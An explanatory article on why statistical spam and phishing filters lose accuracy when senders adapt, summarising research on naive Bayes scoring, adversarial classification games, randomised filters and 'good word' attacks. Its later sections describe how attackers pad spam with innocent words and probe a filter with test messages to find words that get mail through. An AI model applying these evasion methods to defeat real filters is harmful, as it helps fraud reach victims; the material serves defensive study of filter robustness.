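# Why spam and phishing filters degrade when attackers adapt, and which defences last

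## How an email filter decides, and what it means for it to degrade

An email filter is software that delivers some incoming messages to the inbox, sends others to a junk folder or quarantine, and refuses many before they arrive. Early filters followed rules that people wrote. Later ones learn from old messages that people have labelled as wanted or unwanted. A program finds the properties that distinguish the two groups, and the filter looks for those properties in new mail. Senders notice that their mail is being blocked when they stop getting sales or stolen passwords, and some of them change what they send. A filter that worked well in January may then work badly in June, even though nobody has changed it.

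### What the sender needs from the recipient

Spam is unwanted bulk email, usually sent to sell something. Spammers can stay in business even if very few recipients buy, because sending email costs them almost nothing. In *A Plan for Spam*, an essay that made statistical filtering popular among programmers, Graham (2002) put the response rate at 15 per million at best, compared with 3,000 per million for a mailed catalogue.

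Phishing works only if the recipient believes a false claim about who is writing and then gives up credentials, money or access. Spear phishing is written for a particular person or organisation, so only that target has to believe it. In business email compromise (BEC), the attacker impersonates a colleague or supplier and tries to get an employee to do something that is already part of the job, such as paying an invoice. The message often has no link or attachment. Fraudsters frequently work from a real account they have broken into, according to the FBI's *Business Email Compromise* notice, and they do not always ask for a transfer of funds.

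Losses per complaint are far larger for BEC than for phishing. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which collects complaints from the public, lists 191,561 complaints of phishing and spoofing with losses of $216 million, or about $1,100 each, and 24,768 complaints of BEC with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 each. The comparison is rough because the phishing category includes text messages and phone calls, and because each complaint is assigned only one crime type, so a phishing email that led to a larger fraud may be counted under the fraud. Still, the costliest mail is not the most common, which matters for a filter that learns from examples, because a BEC message may exist in a single copy, while a spam run supplies thousands of similar ones.

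### One message through the filter

Consider a message that claims to come from a bank and links to a copy of the bank's login page. Before the receiving server gets any text, it has the network (IP) address of the machine trying to deliver the message. The filter checks how mail from that address has behaved in the past, and refuses or slows the connection if the record is bad or the volume has suddenly jumped. This stops most spam, according to Microsoft's *Built-in security features for all cloud mailboxes*. But in a guide to Defender for Office 365, its more elaborate filter, Microsoft says that attackers now overcome these blocks with relative ease and that the blocks stop less traffic than they used to. Both accounts can be true if crude bulk mail still makes up most of the volume and more careful senders find clean addresses. Suppose the sender of the bank message has found one.

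The next checks concern identity. Email's basic protocol lets a sender write any address in the From line, and three standards partly repair this:

- SPF lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- DKIM adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiver checks against a key that the signing domain publishes.
- DMARC ties those results to the domain in the visible From line, and lets that domain's owner say how receivers should treat mail that fails.

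DMARC is the most directly relevant to phishing, because a message can pass SPF or DKIM for a domain that the recipient never sees. The current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), therefore also requires "alignment": the domain that passed must be identical to the one in the From line or, in the relaxed mode, belong to the same organisation. The IETF, the internet's main standards body, published this text in May 2026, when it moved the protocol onto its formal standards track (*IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification*, 2026).

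The false bank message fails DMARC if its sender forged the exact domain of a bank that has set up DMARC, but it passes if the sender registered a lookalike domain and published valid records for it. Herr and Levine say that DMARC covers neither lookalike domains nor deceptive display names, and that a pass does not make a message safe. A failure does not prove that a message is forged, because some authorised mail also fails the checks. Receivers may also disregard the domain owner's request about how to handle failed messages. Authentication gives a filter a reliable name to which it can attach a reputation, which is a running score of how much of the mail from an address or domain, or containing a link, has been unwanted.

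In Microsoft's design, machine-learning models next score the headers, body text and links, while an antivirus engine compares attachments with known malware. If an attachment matches nothing known, the filter runs a slower test, opening the file in a sandbox, an isolated machine where harmful behaviour does no damage, and recording what the file does. When Defender finds a suspicious attachment, it holds back the whole campaign, meaning all the messages that one attacker has sent for one purpose, until the sandbox returns a result. It tests links in a similar way if an earlier stage has found something odd. Defender also rewrites each link to go through Microsoft's servers first, so that it can check the page again when the user clicks, because a page that was harmless at delivery may have become harmful since.

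Filtering continues after delivery. Microsoft removes messages from mailboxes when it learns that they were malicious, and recipients can report both kinds of mistake. In *Understanding Gmail’s spam filters*, the product manager Neil Kumaran explains that Gmail's filters learn from users' actions, such as clicking "report spam" or showing that they want a sender's mail in the inbox. The filters use these signals along with evidence from IP addresses, domains and authentication.

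### Turning evidence into a score

Each property that a filter measures, such as a word, a link domain or a sending address, is a feature. The simplest way to combine features is naive Bayes, which Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, applied to spam at a time when most filters relied on handwritten rules. Bayes' theorem turns the question "how likely is this message to be spam?" into one that old mail can answer: how often do these features occur in spam, and how often in legitimate mail? The "naive" part is an assumption that features occur independently of one another once the class of the message is fixed. The evidence then multiplies, and in logarithms it adds:

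score = ln [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ ln [P(feature | spam) / P(feature | legitimate)]

The first term reflects how common spam is before the filter has measured anything. The sum runs over the features. A word 20 times more common in spam than in legitimate mail adds ln 20, about 3.0. A word 5 times more common in legitimate mail subtracts ln 5, about 1.6. If spam and legitimate mail are equally common, the first term is zero, and a message with just these two words scores about 1.4, which means odds of 4 to 1 that it is spam, or a probability of 80%.

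Sahami and colleagues blocked a message only if its spam probability was above 99.9%, which is a score of about 6.9. A message with three of the 20-fold words scores 9.0. The gap of 2.1 is the amount of evidence an attacker must remove or offset. Adding one innocent 5-fold word lowers the score to 7.4, which is still high enough to be blocked. Adding a second lowers it to 5.8, and the message goes through.

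The method weighs innocent words as well as suspicious ones, which Graham considered a strength, so an ordinary message with one suspicious word still gets through the filter. In Graham's own mail, two words with spam probabilities of 97% and 99% gave a combined probability of 99.97%, but words that were rare in spam lowered the probability just as strongly.

The independence assumption is false, and the results of Sahami and colleagues give some idea of how much this affects a filter. They trained on 1,538 messages and tested on 251 that had arrived later. With words alone as features, the filter had a recall of 94.3% (recall is the share of malicious or unwanted messages that a filter catches). Of the messages it blocked, 97.1% were junk. If the probabilities had been accurate, the 99.9% threshold should have made that share at least 99.9%. The likely reason for the shortfall is that some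 words nearly always appear in the same messages, so naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice and produces probabilities that are too extreme. Sahami and colleagues did not think the probabilities were very accurate either. Adding about 35 phrases and 20 other properties, such as the type of domain the sender used, raised recall to 98.3%, and the filter blocked no legitimate messages.

Later linear models, such as logistic regression, also add up weights but set them differently. Naive Bayes computes each weight from that feature's own counts, whereas logistic regression adjusts all the weights together to fit the training mail, so two words that always occur together count as one piece of evidence rather than two. Transformers, the neural networks behind large language models, have no fixed weight per word. They split a message into fragments and, in each layer, recompute the representation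 of each fragment from the others around it, so "invoice" can count differently in a reply to a known supplier than beside a new account number. The output is still usually a number that the operator compares with a threshold, but nobody can explain that number by reading a list of word weights.

### Why false alarms set the threshold

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If losing a legitimate message is C times as bad as delivering an unwanted one, blocking makes sense only when the odds that the message is unwanted exceed C to 1. A threshold of 99.9% treats one lost message as equal to 999 delivered spams. Graham thought that for most users a lost message was about ten times as bad as a delivered spam. He blocked messages above 90%, which is odds of 9 to 1, but added a margin by counting every appearance of a word in legitimate mail twice. *Raising the Baseline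 for High-Precision Text Classifiers* describes users as stricter, accepting a filter only as long as the chance of losing something important is negligible. In a follow-up essay, *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham discussed another filter, from 1998, that caught 92% of spam and wrongly blocked 1.16% of legitimate mail. He believed those numbers explained why hardly anyone had taken up the idea.

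The problem is harder for phishing than for spam because phishing is rarer. Suppose 1,000,000 messages arrive and 1,000 of them are phishing. A filter with 95% recall catches 950 of those. If its false positive rate, the share of legitimate messages it wrongly blocks, is 0.1%, it also blocks 999 of the 999,000 legitimate messages. More than half of the messages it blocks are therefore legitimate, despite its high recall and low false positive rate.

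The log-odds formula gives the same result. In this stream the starting term is ln (1,000/999,000), or about -6.9. A message needs evidence worth 6.9 to reach even odds and 13.8 to reach 99.9%. In the mail that Sahami and colleagues used, 88% of messages were junk, so a message started at about +2.0.

Microsoft's service targets for its cloud mailboxes are more than 99% of spam caught and fewer than 1 false positive in 250,000. These are not measurements, but they show that Microsoft worries more about blocking legitimate mail than about letting spam through. At 1 in 250,000 legitimate messages, the filter in the example would raise about 4 false alarms instead of 999. Early experiments were too small to test a rate that low. The percentages that Sahami and colleagues report imply about 76 legitimate messages in the test set, and zero errors in 76 is compatible with a true rate of nearly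 4%.

Raising the threshold protects legitimate mail, but it also helps attackers, because each point the operator adds is one fewer that they have to remove from a message's score. A typical phishing message exceeds the threshold by only a small margin, partly because the operator has to avoid blocking legitimate mail.

### What degrading means

A filter degrades when its recall on current mail falls at the same false positive rate, or its false positive rate on that mail rises at the same recall. Both rates must be compared because an operator can always raise recall by blocking more legitimate mail.

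It is difficult to tell from outside whether a filter is degrading. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* states that the company blocks nearly 10 million spam emails every minute and stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. At that volume, about 14 billion emails a day, a miss rate of even 0.1% would let through some 14 million messages daily. Nobody outside Google can check the percentage, and Google itself has to estimate it, because it learns of a missed message only if someone reports it or later evidence exposes it. Reports are an imperfect guide. In *Email scams surge over the holiday*, Google credits new defences for a 35% fall in the scams that users reported over one holiday month compared with the year before, but reports would also fall if fewer people recognised the scams.

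Degradation has more than one cause. In evasion, the attacker changes a message so that the existing filter lets it through, without changing the filter itself. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data or user reports from which the filter learns, for instance by using accounts they control to mark unwanted mail as wanted. The damage appears after the next round of training and can affect messages that nobody has altered. Retraining on recent mail is therefore a natural remedy for evasion, but it is also how poisoned data affects the filter.

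Concept drift is the broader term for any change over time in the mail a filter receives. Some drift involves no attacker, as when shops send more promotions in December or an employee changes jobs and starts to receive mail about different things. The causes are hard to tell apart in the data. For example, Google reports that 63% of the malicious documents Gmail blocks differ from day to day, which could reflect attackers altering files to escape recognition or simply new campaigns replacing old ones.

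All of these methods assume that future mail will resemble past mail and that senders will not react to the filter. Ordinary testing covers only the first assumption. Sahami and colleagues tested on messages that arrived after the training messages, which gives some protection against overlooking drift. But the senders of those messages had never encountered the filter and had no reason to write around it. A test on stored mail, however recent, can't show how senders would respond to the filter.

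In 2002, Graham asked how well spammers could do if they knew exactly how the filter worked. He was hopeful because they would have to make their mail indistinguishable from each recipient's ordinary mail, and a sales pitch can hardly do that and still sell. The argument is good for spam filtering but much weaker for BEC, where a request to pay an invoice already looks like the ordinary mail of the person who pays invoices.

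## Why a filter loses accuracy when senders respond to it

Graham asked how well spammers could do if they knew exactly how a filter worked. Two years later, *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated this question mathematically, modelling filtering as a game between an attacker and a filter operator with different aims. It calculates the best move for an attacker who knows everything about the filter, then the best reply for an operator who knows everything about the attacker. Much of the later work builds on this model or tries to remove one of its assumptions.

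### The cheapest disguise

The filter's operator gains from each correct decision and loses from each mistake, and losing a legitimate message is a worse mistake than delivering spam. The attacker gains when spam reaches the inbox. The attacker can alter the spam but not other people's legitimate mail, and every alteration has some disadvantage, which may be an expense or a less effective message. For example, if a seller removes the product's selling points from an advertisement, fewer readers will buy.

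Write LO(xᵢ) for the amount that feature i adds to the log-odds score when its value is xᵢ. The attacker looks for the cheapest set of changes that closes the gap between the message's score and the blocking threshold:

minimise Σ Wᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ)

subject to Σ [LO(xᵢ) − LO(x′ᵢ)] ≥ gap

Here x′ᵢ is the value that the attacker gives to feature i, and Wᵢ is the cost of that change. Leaving a feature alone costs nothing and removes nothing. The solution is the disguise with the lowest total cost for that message. The attacker uses it only if that cost is below the gain from having the message delivered instead of blocked. Otherwise the attacker sends the message unaltered and the filter catches it.

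Suppose the gap is 3.0 and success is worth 4 to the attacker. Change A removes 2.0 from the score at a cost of 1, change B removes 1.5 at a cost of 1, and change C removes 3.5 at a cost of 5. Neither A nor B is enough alone, but together they remove 3.5 at a cost of 2, so the attacker makes both changes for a gain of 2. Now suppose B's cost rises to 4, perhaps because B means sending from a domain with a good record rather than rewording a sentence. The attacker can then close the gap only by spending at least 5, either on A and B together or on C alone, which is more than success is worth. The filter's weights, threshold and accuracy on old mail haven't changed, so a test on stored messages would not show that evasion had become unprofitable.

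The operator could also stop this attacker by lowering the threshold. With a gap of 3.6 and the original prices, A and B together fall just short, as does C alone, and the cheapest combination that works costs 6. But a lower threshold blocks more legitimate mail, whereas making B more expensive for attackers need not.

Finding the lowest-cost disguise exactly is a version of the knapsack problem, in which someone chooses items by weight and price, and the exact solution can take very long when there are many features. Dalvi and colleagues avoided this by rounding the log-odds to fixed steps, which lets a program build up the answer one feature at a time. They also found a shortcut, which divides the gap by the value of success, giving 3.0/4 = 0.75 in the example. If no change removes at least that much per unit of cost, no disguise is worthwhile. The shortcut does not settle the example,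 because A still removes 2.0 per unit after B's cost rises, although the attacker can use A only once.

### Drift and reaction

Dalvi and colleagues argued that existing learning methods for following concept drift did not solve the problem, because they accounted for changes in mail over time, but not for changes made in response to the filter.

If a spammer switches from selling watches to selling loans, recall falls because the filter has seen few loan advertisements. Retraining on recent mail restores it. The switch had nothing to do with the filter, so the new mail stays the same while the filter catches up. If the spammer has disguised the mail with changes A and B to evade the filter, retraining will make those changes less effective, but it will also alter the weights from which the spammer works out the next disguise. If some change D is as easy and effective as B used to be, the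 spammer can replace B with D and lose almost nothing. Retraining gives lasting protection only if it leaves the spammer with no easy substitutes. Recall on last month's mail doesn't show whether any remain, since it measures performance against last month's disguise.

Real mail contains both kinds of change. Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, described how spam changed as different products and scams became popular, and how spammers hid their text once simple word filters were common. Some evidence that spammers react to filters comes from *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics* (2012), a study of about 128,000 emails that compares the quarterly averages of 20 summary features in spam and legitimate mail between January 2001 and July 2003. On one feature that the study singles out, the average for spam moved towards the average for legitimate mail, which stayed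 nearly constant. There is no obvious reason why ordinary turnover in products would cause a shift in that direction. The trend is what one would expect if spammers were making their mail resemble legitimate mail, but it isn't proof, since more respectable businesses taking up bulk email could also have caused it.

### The spam experiments

Dalvi and colleagues tested their model on two collections of email. Ling-Spam has 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list received. Email-Data has 642 legitimate messages about conferences and jobs, and 789 spam messages. They divided each collection into ten parts and tested a naive Bayes filter on each part after training it on the other nine.

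A delivered spam was worth 20 units to the simulated attacker, who could spend them in one of three ways:

- adding words at 1 unit each, so at most about 20 words;
- adding words at 0.1 units per character, so at most about 200 characters;
- replacing words with synonyms from a dictionary at 1 unit each.

The operator gained 1 for each correct decision, lost 1 for each delivered spam and lost 10 for each blocked legitimate message. With those values, blocking a message makes sense when the odds that it is spam exceed 5.5 to 1. The table shows how many of Ling-Spam's 481 spam messages got through.

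| Attacker's changes | Ordinary filter | Adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not reported |
| Words, priced per word | 481 | 93 |
| Words, priced per character | 477 | 94 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter's recall fell from 80% to zero after the attacker added words. Its false positives did not change, because the attacker left the legitimate mail alone. Dalvi and colleagues also simulated drift without an attacker by training on Ling-Spam and testing on Email-Data, after correcting for the different proportions of spam. The results were only marginally worse than with training on Email-Data itself. In these experiments, moving to a different body of mail did far less damage than a deliberate response to the filter.

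The adversary-aware filter changes one term in the naive Bayes calculation. It replaces the probability that a spammer would write the message as it stands with the total probability of all the original spam messages that the attacker would have turned into it. This works well against added words because a perfectly rational attacker predictably adds the most useful innocent words first and stops as soon as the message passes, so the disguised messages have a lot in common. Synonyms were harder to undo. When Dalvi and colleagues raised the penalty for a lost legitimate message to 1,000, the ordinary filter let through 165 spam messages under no attack and 414 under the synonym attack. The adversary-aware filter let through 229 under the same attack.

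The adversary-aware filter also reduced false positives from 2 to 0 when attackers added words. Dalvi and colleagues explain that an attacker is unlikely to send spam unaltered, so a message that looks like undisguised spam is probably a legitimate message that happens to contain spam-like words. Their formula assumes that attackers always disguise spam when a disguise would get it past the filter at a profit. The filter would therefore deliver obvious spam if an attacker could have profitably disguised it but sent it unaltered. The published results do not include a test of the adversary-aware filter on unaltered spam.

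The same weakness appeared in a milder form when the game was repeated. After each round, the simulated attacker used the current filter's decisions to train a naive Bayes copy of it, then worked out a new disguise against the copy. The operator then adapted to that disguise. The adversary-aware filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but the operator's results kept alternating between two values. Words the attacker added to spam in one round stopped looking innocent in the next, so the attacker dropped them. Once they disappeared from spam, they looked innocent again, and the attacker went back to using them.

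### How well real attackers fit the model

The calculation assumes that each side knows the other's costs and gains, and that the attacker knows the filter's weights and always finds the best disguise. Dalvi and colleagues thought full knowledge was unlikely in practice, although each side could make a rough guess.

The assumption about the weights has some theoretical support. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, proved that if an operator can efficiently learn a given type of filter from labelled mail, an attacker can efficiently learn a close copy from the filter's decisions. The attacker uses those decisions as labels and solves the same kind of learning problem. But the proof assumes the attacker can observe as many decisions as the learning method needs, while real spammers may have only a few test messages and incomplete information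 about what happened to them.

The attacker's costs and gains are harder to observe. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in a paper also called *Adversarial classification*, replaced the known values with probability distributions. Their program simulates many attackers with slightly different preferences, and weights each possible original message by how often those attackers turn it into the one that arrived. This version and one with fixed values did about equally well when the attacker behaved as the operator had assumed. When the attacker's beliefs about the filter differed from what the operator had assumed, the fixed version lost accuracy, while the version with distributions remained above 87% accurate.

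Naveiro and colleagues also let the attacker add up to two words to each spam message in three collections. On Ling-Spam and on Enron-Spam, a collection built on a company's email, the ordinary naive Bayes filter missed all of the attacked spam. Their method missed 5.7% on Ling-Spam and 30.5% on Enron-Spam, but it also blocked 3.9% and 13.2% of the legitimate messages. The ordinary filter did no better on legitimate messages. No mail service could use either filter as it stands; Microsoft, for example, aims for one false positive in 250,000. The amount of computation their method needs also grows quickly, because a filter with n word features allows 2ⁿ possible alterations, so they limited the attacker to one or two words.

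People are much worse at evasion than the model's attacker. Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, recruited 265 people online to edit spam and phishing messages so that they would pass a naive Bayes filter while staying close to the original. Participants had 20 attempts per task, saw the result after each one, and earned between $1 and $5 per task depending on their best score. The filter still blocked 77% of the submissions. The share blocked fell with practice, but there was little sign that the successful messages got closer to the original. More than 45% of the edits changed only one or two characters. Less than 3% used synonyms, one of the three strategies that Dalvi and colleagues had simulated.

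These participants weren't spammers, who have more practice and more to gain, so the 77% is weak evidence of how much spam a real filter would stop. The experiment is better evidence of which messages are hard to disguise. Participants found it harder to evade the filter when it used more of the original message's words as features. Designers usually limit the number of features because a machine-learning model with too many can fit chance patterns in its training data. Ke and colleagues warn that removing features aggressively also helps attackers, because they don't have to change words that the filter ignores.

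### Looking for an end state

Dalvi and colleagues mostly studied one move by each player. An alternative is to look for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Dalvi and colleagues proved that their game has one if every change either costs one unit or is impossible, but in general there are too many possible strategies to search.

Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, used a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds after seeing the move. In their version, the attacker changes the spam, then the operator retunes the filter. The attacker expects this and chooses the change that will earn the most after the filter has adapted. For example, a detector might flag any computer that sends more than a certain number of emails a day. An attacker who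 controls an infected computer can send fewer emails, but each reduction loses sales. The operator can lower the limit, but too low a limit would flag too many ordinary users. The game ends when neither side has a reason to make further changes, and the operator can assess in advance whether the detector would still be useful at that point.

A feature that separates spam well today may be nearly useless in that end state. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues compared three artificial features in a setting where half of all items were bad. Each feature followed a bell curve in each class. The starting errors below follow from those curves, and the researchers calculated the final errors.

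| Feature | Distance between class averages, in standard deviations | Penalty for changing it | Error at the start | Error at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| Second | 2.5 | 0.45 | 11% | 13% |
| Third | 3.0 | 0 | 7% | 23% |

The third feature is the best at the start and the worst at the end, because the attacker loses nothing by changing it. An operator who tested the features on old mail would choose it. The first feature has the highest penalty, but it isn't the best choice because it separated the classes poorly to begin with.

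The same thing happened with combinations of features. In a simulation where 30% of items were bad, one pair of features had an error of 2.3% at first and an estimated 29.7% after the attacker responded, which is hardly better than letting everything through. Another pair's error rose from 7.7% to 12.5%.

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues then simulated features that are either present or absent, as words are in many spam filters. If an attacker can make every such feature as rare in spam as it is in legitimate mail, the features carry no evidence and the filter has only the overall proportion of spam to go by. In one example, 80% of the mail was spam, or odds of 4 to 1. When losing a legitimate message was six times as bad as delivering a spam, those odds were too low to justify blocking anything. At equilibrium the filter delivered everything, and the attacker did not have to remove all of the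 evidence to achieve this. When losing a legitimate message was only three times as bad, the attacker had to stop disguising spam earlier, because a heavier disguise would have made it worthwhile for the operator to block all mail. A strong preference for protecting legitimate mail therefore gives the attacker a second advantage, in addition to the smaller gap.

All of these results come from simulations with invented penalties. The method is useful for comparing features, but an operator would first have to estimate the real penalty to an attacker for changing each one, which is especially difficult for words.

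Researchers also disagree about which side should move first. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, put the filter first, because it is already running when a spammer starts to rewrite messages. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues in effect treat the operator's choice of features as made before the game begins, so that only the retuning of the filter comes after the spammer's move. Other researchers have both sides move at once. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, a 2020 survey, describes one such spam game, whose designers worked out when it has exactly one equilibrium. The order does not always matter much. In the game that *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) analyses, the operator's equilibrium strategy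 minimises the worst possible loss, whether or not the attacker sees it first.

Benfield and colleagues used 68,338 real emails from 1993 to 2007 to compare an ordinary logistic regression filter with one trained against a simulated attacker. They trained both on the earliest 2,000 emails and tested them on the rest year by year. The ordinary filter got steadily worse. The filter trained against a simulated attacker was generally worse than the ordinary one up to 2001 and better in later years. It worked best when the amount of simulated spam was 5% or 7.5% of the real spam in the training set. The version with 25% was the worst in almost every year.

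This is some evidence that a model of the attacker can anticipate the direction in which spam will change. It is weaker evidence for using a filter built on such a model, because nobody runs a filter for years without retraining it, and the comparison did not include one retrained on newer mail. The results also depended heavily on the simulation's starting values, and an operator in the 1990s would have had no later mail to test which ones worked well.

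### Making the filter unpredictable

If attackers succeed by working out what the filter will do, an obvious defence is to make it less predictable. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) gives a formal argument for this in a game where both sides can keep adapting. An attacker can learn exactly how much to change a message to get past a fixed threshold, but a random threshold leaves some chance of being caught after any given change.

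Vorobeychik and Li found that whether an operator with two classifiers should pick one at random for each message depends on the kind of attack. Let Δ be the share of messages on which the two disagree. In a targeted attack, the attacker constructs a message that gets past one classifier. If the operator uses the other, the message still gets through with probability 1 − Δ. The operator's best policy is to use each classifier half the time, even if one is less accurate, and the attack then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2. Against indiscriminate attacks, which is how they describe most spam, the operator should usually use only the more accurate classifier. The main exception is when attackers can do much more damage to that one.

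Randomising between two classifiers gives little protection against a targeted attack if both are accurate. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 2% of messages can disagree on at most 4%, so a targeted attack still succeeds at least 98% of the time. Greater disagreement gives more protection, but it also means that at least one classifier makes more mistakes. If the attacker can find a message that gets past both, randomising doesn't help. Vorobeychik and Li saw the same trade-off in experiments on the Enron emails, where they trained two classifiers on separate halves of the features. Switching between them made the filter harder to copy, but the advantage shrank as the training set grew and the two agreed more often.

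Some of the benefit of these designs may not come from randomness. Rota Bulò and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested several classifiers on emails from 2007. All of them did well when there was no attack. Under attack, the important difference was that two of them spread their weights more evenly over the features, so an attacker had to change more features to lower the score by the same amount. An operator can spread weights evenly without making any decision at random.

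The experiment with human participants supports randomness more than the theory does. For some tasks, Ke and colleagues reversed the filter's decision at random 10% of the time. The participants' average score fell from 26.9 to 20.3, and the share of submissions that the filter blocked rose from 77% to 82%. Random reversals alone would have lowered that share to about 72%, because most submissions were failing and reversals would have let some of them through, so the participants must have become worse at writing messages that could pass. Each misleading result also made later attempts more likely to fail, which suggests that people drew wrong conclusions from it. Vorobeychik and Li's attacker, who can observe any number of decisions, would average out most of this noise.

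A mail service could not copy the experiment directly, because reversing 10% of all decisions would block about a tenth of legitimate mail. Adding noise only to messages that score close to the threshold would affect far fewer legitimate ones, but Ke and colleagues did not test whether that would confuse attackers as much.

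## Adding innocent words and testing what gets through

The attackers in these models either know the filter's weights or can observe as many of its decisions as they like. Spammers in the early 2000s could usually do neither, but they knew that statistical filters count innocent words in a message's favour. They began to pad their advertisements with unrelated words, sentences or paragraphs.

People in the industry disagreed about whether padding spam with innocent words worked. Many called this "poisoning", although it is a form of evasion. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noticed that their opinions matched their products. Two companies that sold other kinds of filter said that padding defeated Bayesian ones, while a company with a Bayesian filter said it had little effect. Graham-Cumming had an interest too, as a developer of POPFile, a free Bayesian filter,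 but he had run some tests.

### Guessing which words look innocent

In 2004, Graham-Cumming added random words to a short spam message and sent many versions of it through POPFile. Only 0.04% of them got through.

Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), got a different answer from a similar test. They took a very short advertisement that two free filters, CRM114 and SpamBayes, both caught, and added between 10 and 400 words to it. For each length they made 1,000 versions with words from a dictionary and 1,000 with common English words, after removing the spammy ones from the list. CRM114 caught all of them. The common words even tended to raise its spam score, perhaps because the padding happened to contain sequences that CRM114 associated with spam. SpamBayes, which can also label a message "unsure", did much worse:

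| Words added | Dictionary words: spam / unsure / legitimate | Common words: spam / unsure / legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 937 / 63 / 0 | 772 / 228 / 0 |
| 50 | 484 / 516 / 0 | 16 / 984 / 0 |
| 100 | 22 / 978 / 0 | 0 / 57 / 943 |
| 200 | 0 / 731 / 269 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |
| 400 | 0 / 142 / 858 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |

Graham-Cumming later wrote that 50 common words were enough to get the message past SpamBayes. That is true only if "unsure" counts as getting past, because SpamBayes labelled none of those 1,000 versions legitimate.

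The experiment does not show whether the two filters performed differently because of their design or their training. Wittel and Wu trained SpamBayes on all 6,000 messages in their collection but trained CRM114 only on its own mistakes, as its documentation recommended. They also used a single advertisement with almost no header information. Graham-Cumming reports that critics objected to this because most Bayesian filters rely heavily on headers, and a real spam message would have given SpamBayes more evidence to weigh against the padding.

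*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005), a larger study, helps explain why random words can fail. Lowd and Meek used 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users to train two filters, one based on naive Bayes and the other on logistic regression (which they call maximum entropy). They then calculated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. No number of random dictionary words was enough, because the average dictionary word counted as evidence of spam in both filters. By then most email was spam, and a lot of it contained random words, so an unusual word was more likely to have come from a spammer than from a legitimate sender. The earlier tests may have disagreed for the same reason, since the effect of random words depends on how much padded spam a filter has already learned from.

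Common English words did better, but an attacker needed roughly 850 to 2,100 of them, depending on the filter and the source of the word list. These words are usually common in spam too, so each one changes the score very little.

The best guesses came from comparing a public collection of ordinary text with one of spam. Attackers can't easily get other people's legitimate mail, but they can get news articles or old newsgroup posts, and plenty of spam. Lowd and Meek ranked words by how much more common they were in the ordinary text than in the spam. Naive Bayes calculates its weights in a similar way, so the attacker in effect builds a rough copy of the filter without contacting it. With the best list for each filter, 112 words were enough against naive Bayes and 149 against logistic regression. But the list that worked best against one filter worked worst against the other, taking 735 and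 257 words respectively, so an attacker who could only guess would not have known which list to use.

### Asking the filter

Lowd and Meek call guessing a passive attack. In an active attack, the attacker sends test messages to an account that the filter protects and checks where they end up. Graham-Cumming had also done this, sending 10,000 padded messages to one user, each with a remote image that showed whether the message had been opened. He trained a second Bayesian filter on the results, which gave him a small set of words that could get spam through to that user. He considered the method impractical.

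His approach worked only if some random groups of words got a message through, because an attacker whose test messages are all blocked learns almost nothing. Lowd and Meek avoided this problem by first finding a message that the filter only just blocks. They started with one blocked and one delivered message, and turned one into the other a word at a time until the verdict changed. If adding a single word to the borderline message gets it delivered, the filter must count that word as innocent. The attacker can detect the effect of one word from a yes-or-no verdict because the message is so close to the threshold.

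They tested two versions of this search, 100 times against each filter. The quicker one stops when it has found enough innocent words. The more thorough one also works out which are the strongest, by checking which of them can outweigh particular spammy words. The table gives the number of added words that would get half of the blocked spam through:

| How the attacker finds the words | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
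|---|---|---|
| Best guess, no tests | 112 | 149 |
| Quicker search | 59 (3,083 tests) | 20 (4,262 tests) |
| Thorough search | 29 (61,982 tests) | 9 (68,987 tests) |

Logistic regression filtered ordinary mail more accurately than naive Bayes, missing 31% less spam at the same false positive rate, but it was much easier to defeat with test messages. It gave a few features very large weights. Its most innocent feature offset 63% of the gap between a typical blocked spam's score and the filter's threshold, compared with 13% for the most innocent feature in naive Bayes. Attackers who can send test messages will find these features, though those who can only guess may never do so. Lowd and Meek retrained the logistic regression filter with a stronger penalty on large weights. Attackers then needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to defeat than naive Bayes.

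These figures probably underestimate how vulnerable a working filter of this kind would have been. Lowd and Meek set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, partly because some users had mislabelled their mail. When they tried 5%, the filters became more vulnerable, as one would expect from the smaller gap. No mail service could block even 5% of legitimate mail. But a modern service uses far more evidence than words, and padding a message doesn't change the sender's reputation.

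### Retraining and other responses

Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. They simulated attackers who added random words from a list of 1,000 innocent ones to each spam message until it passed or contained 100 added words. The naive Bayes filter blocked 63% less spam when the list came from the quicker search and 87% less when it came from the thorough one. The logistic regression filter blocked over 99% less with either list. After retraining on 5,000 messages in which the spam was padded in the same way, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack, and in most cases slightly more.

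Wittel and Wu had found that training helped much less. After they trained SpamBayes on the original advertisement, the number of versions with 100 common words that it labelled legitimate fell only from 943 to 735. With 200 common words, it still labelled all 1,000 legitimate. This training taught SpamBayes nothing about the padding, whereas Lowd and Meek trained their filters on padded messages, so the added words stopped counting as innocent.

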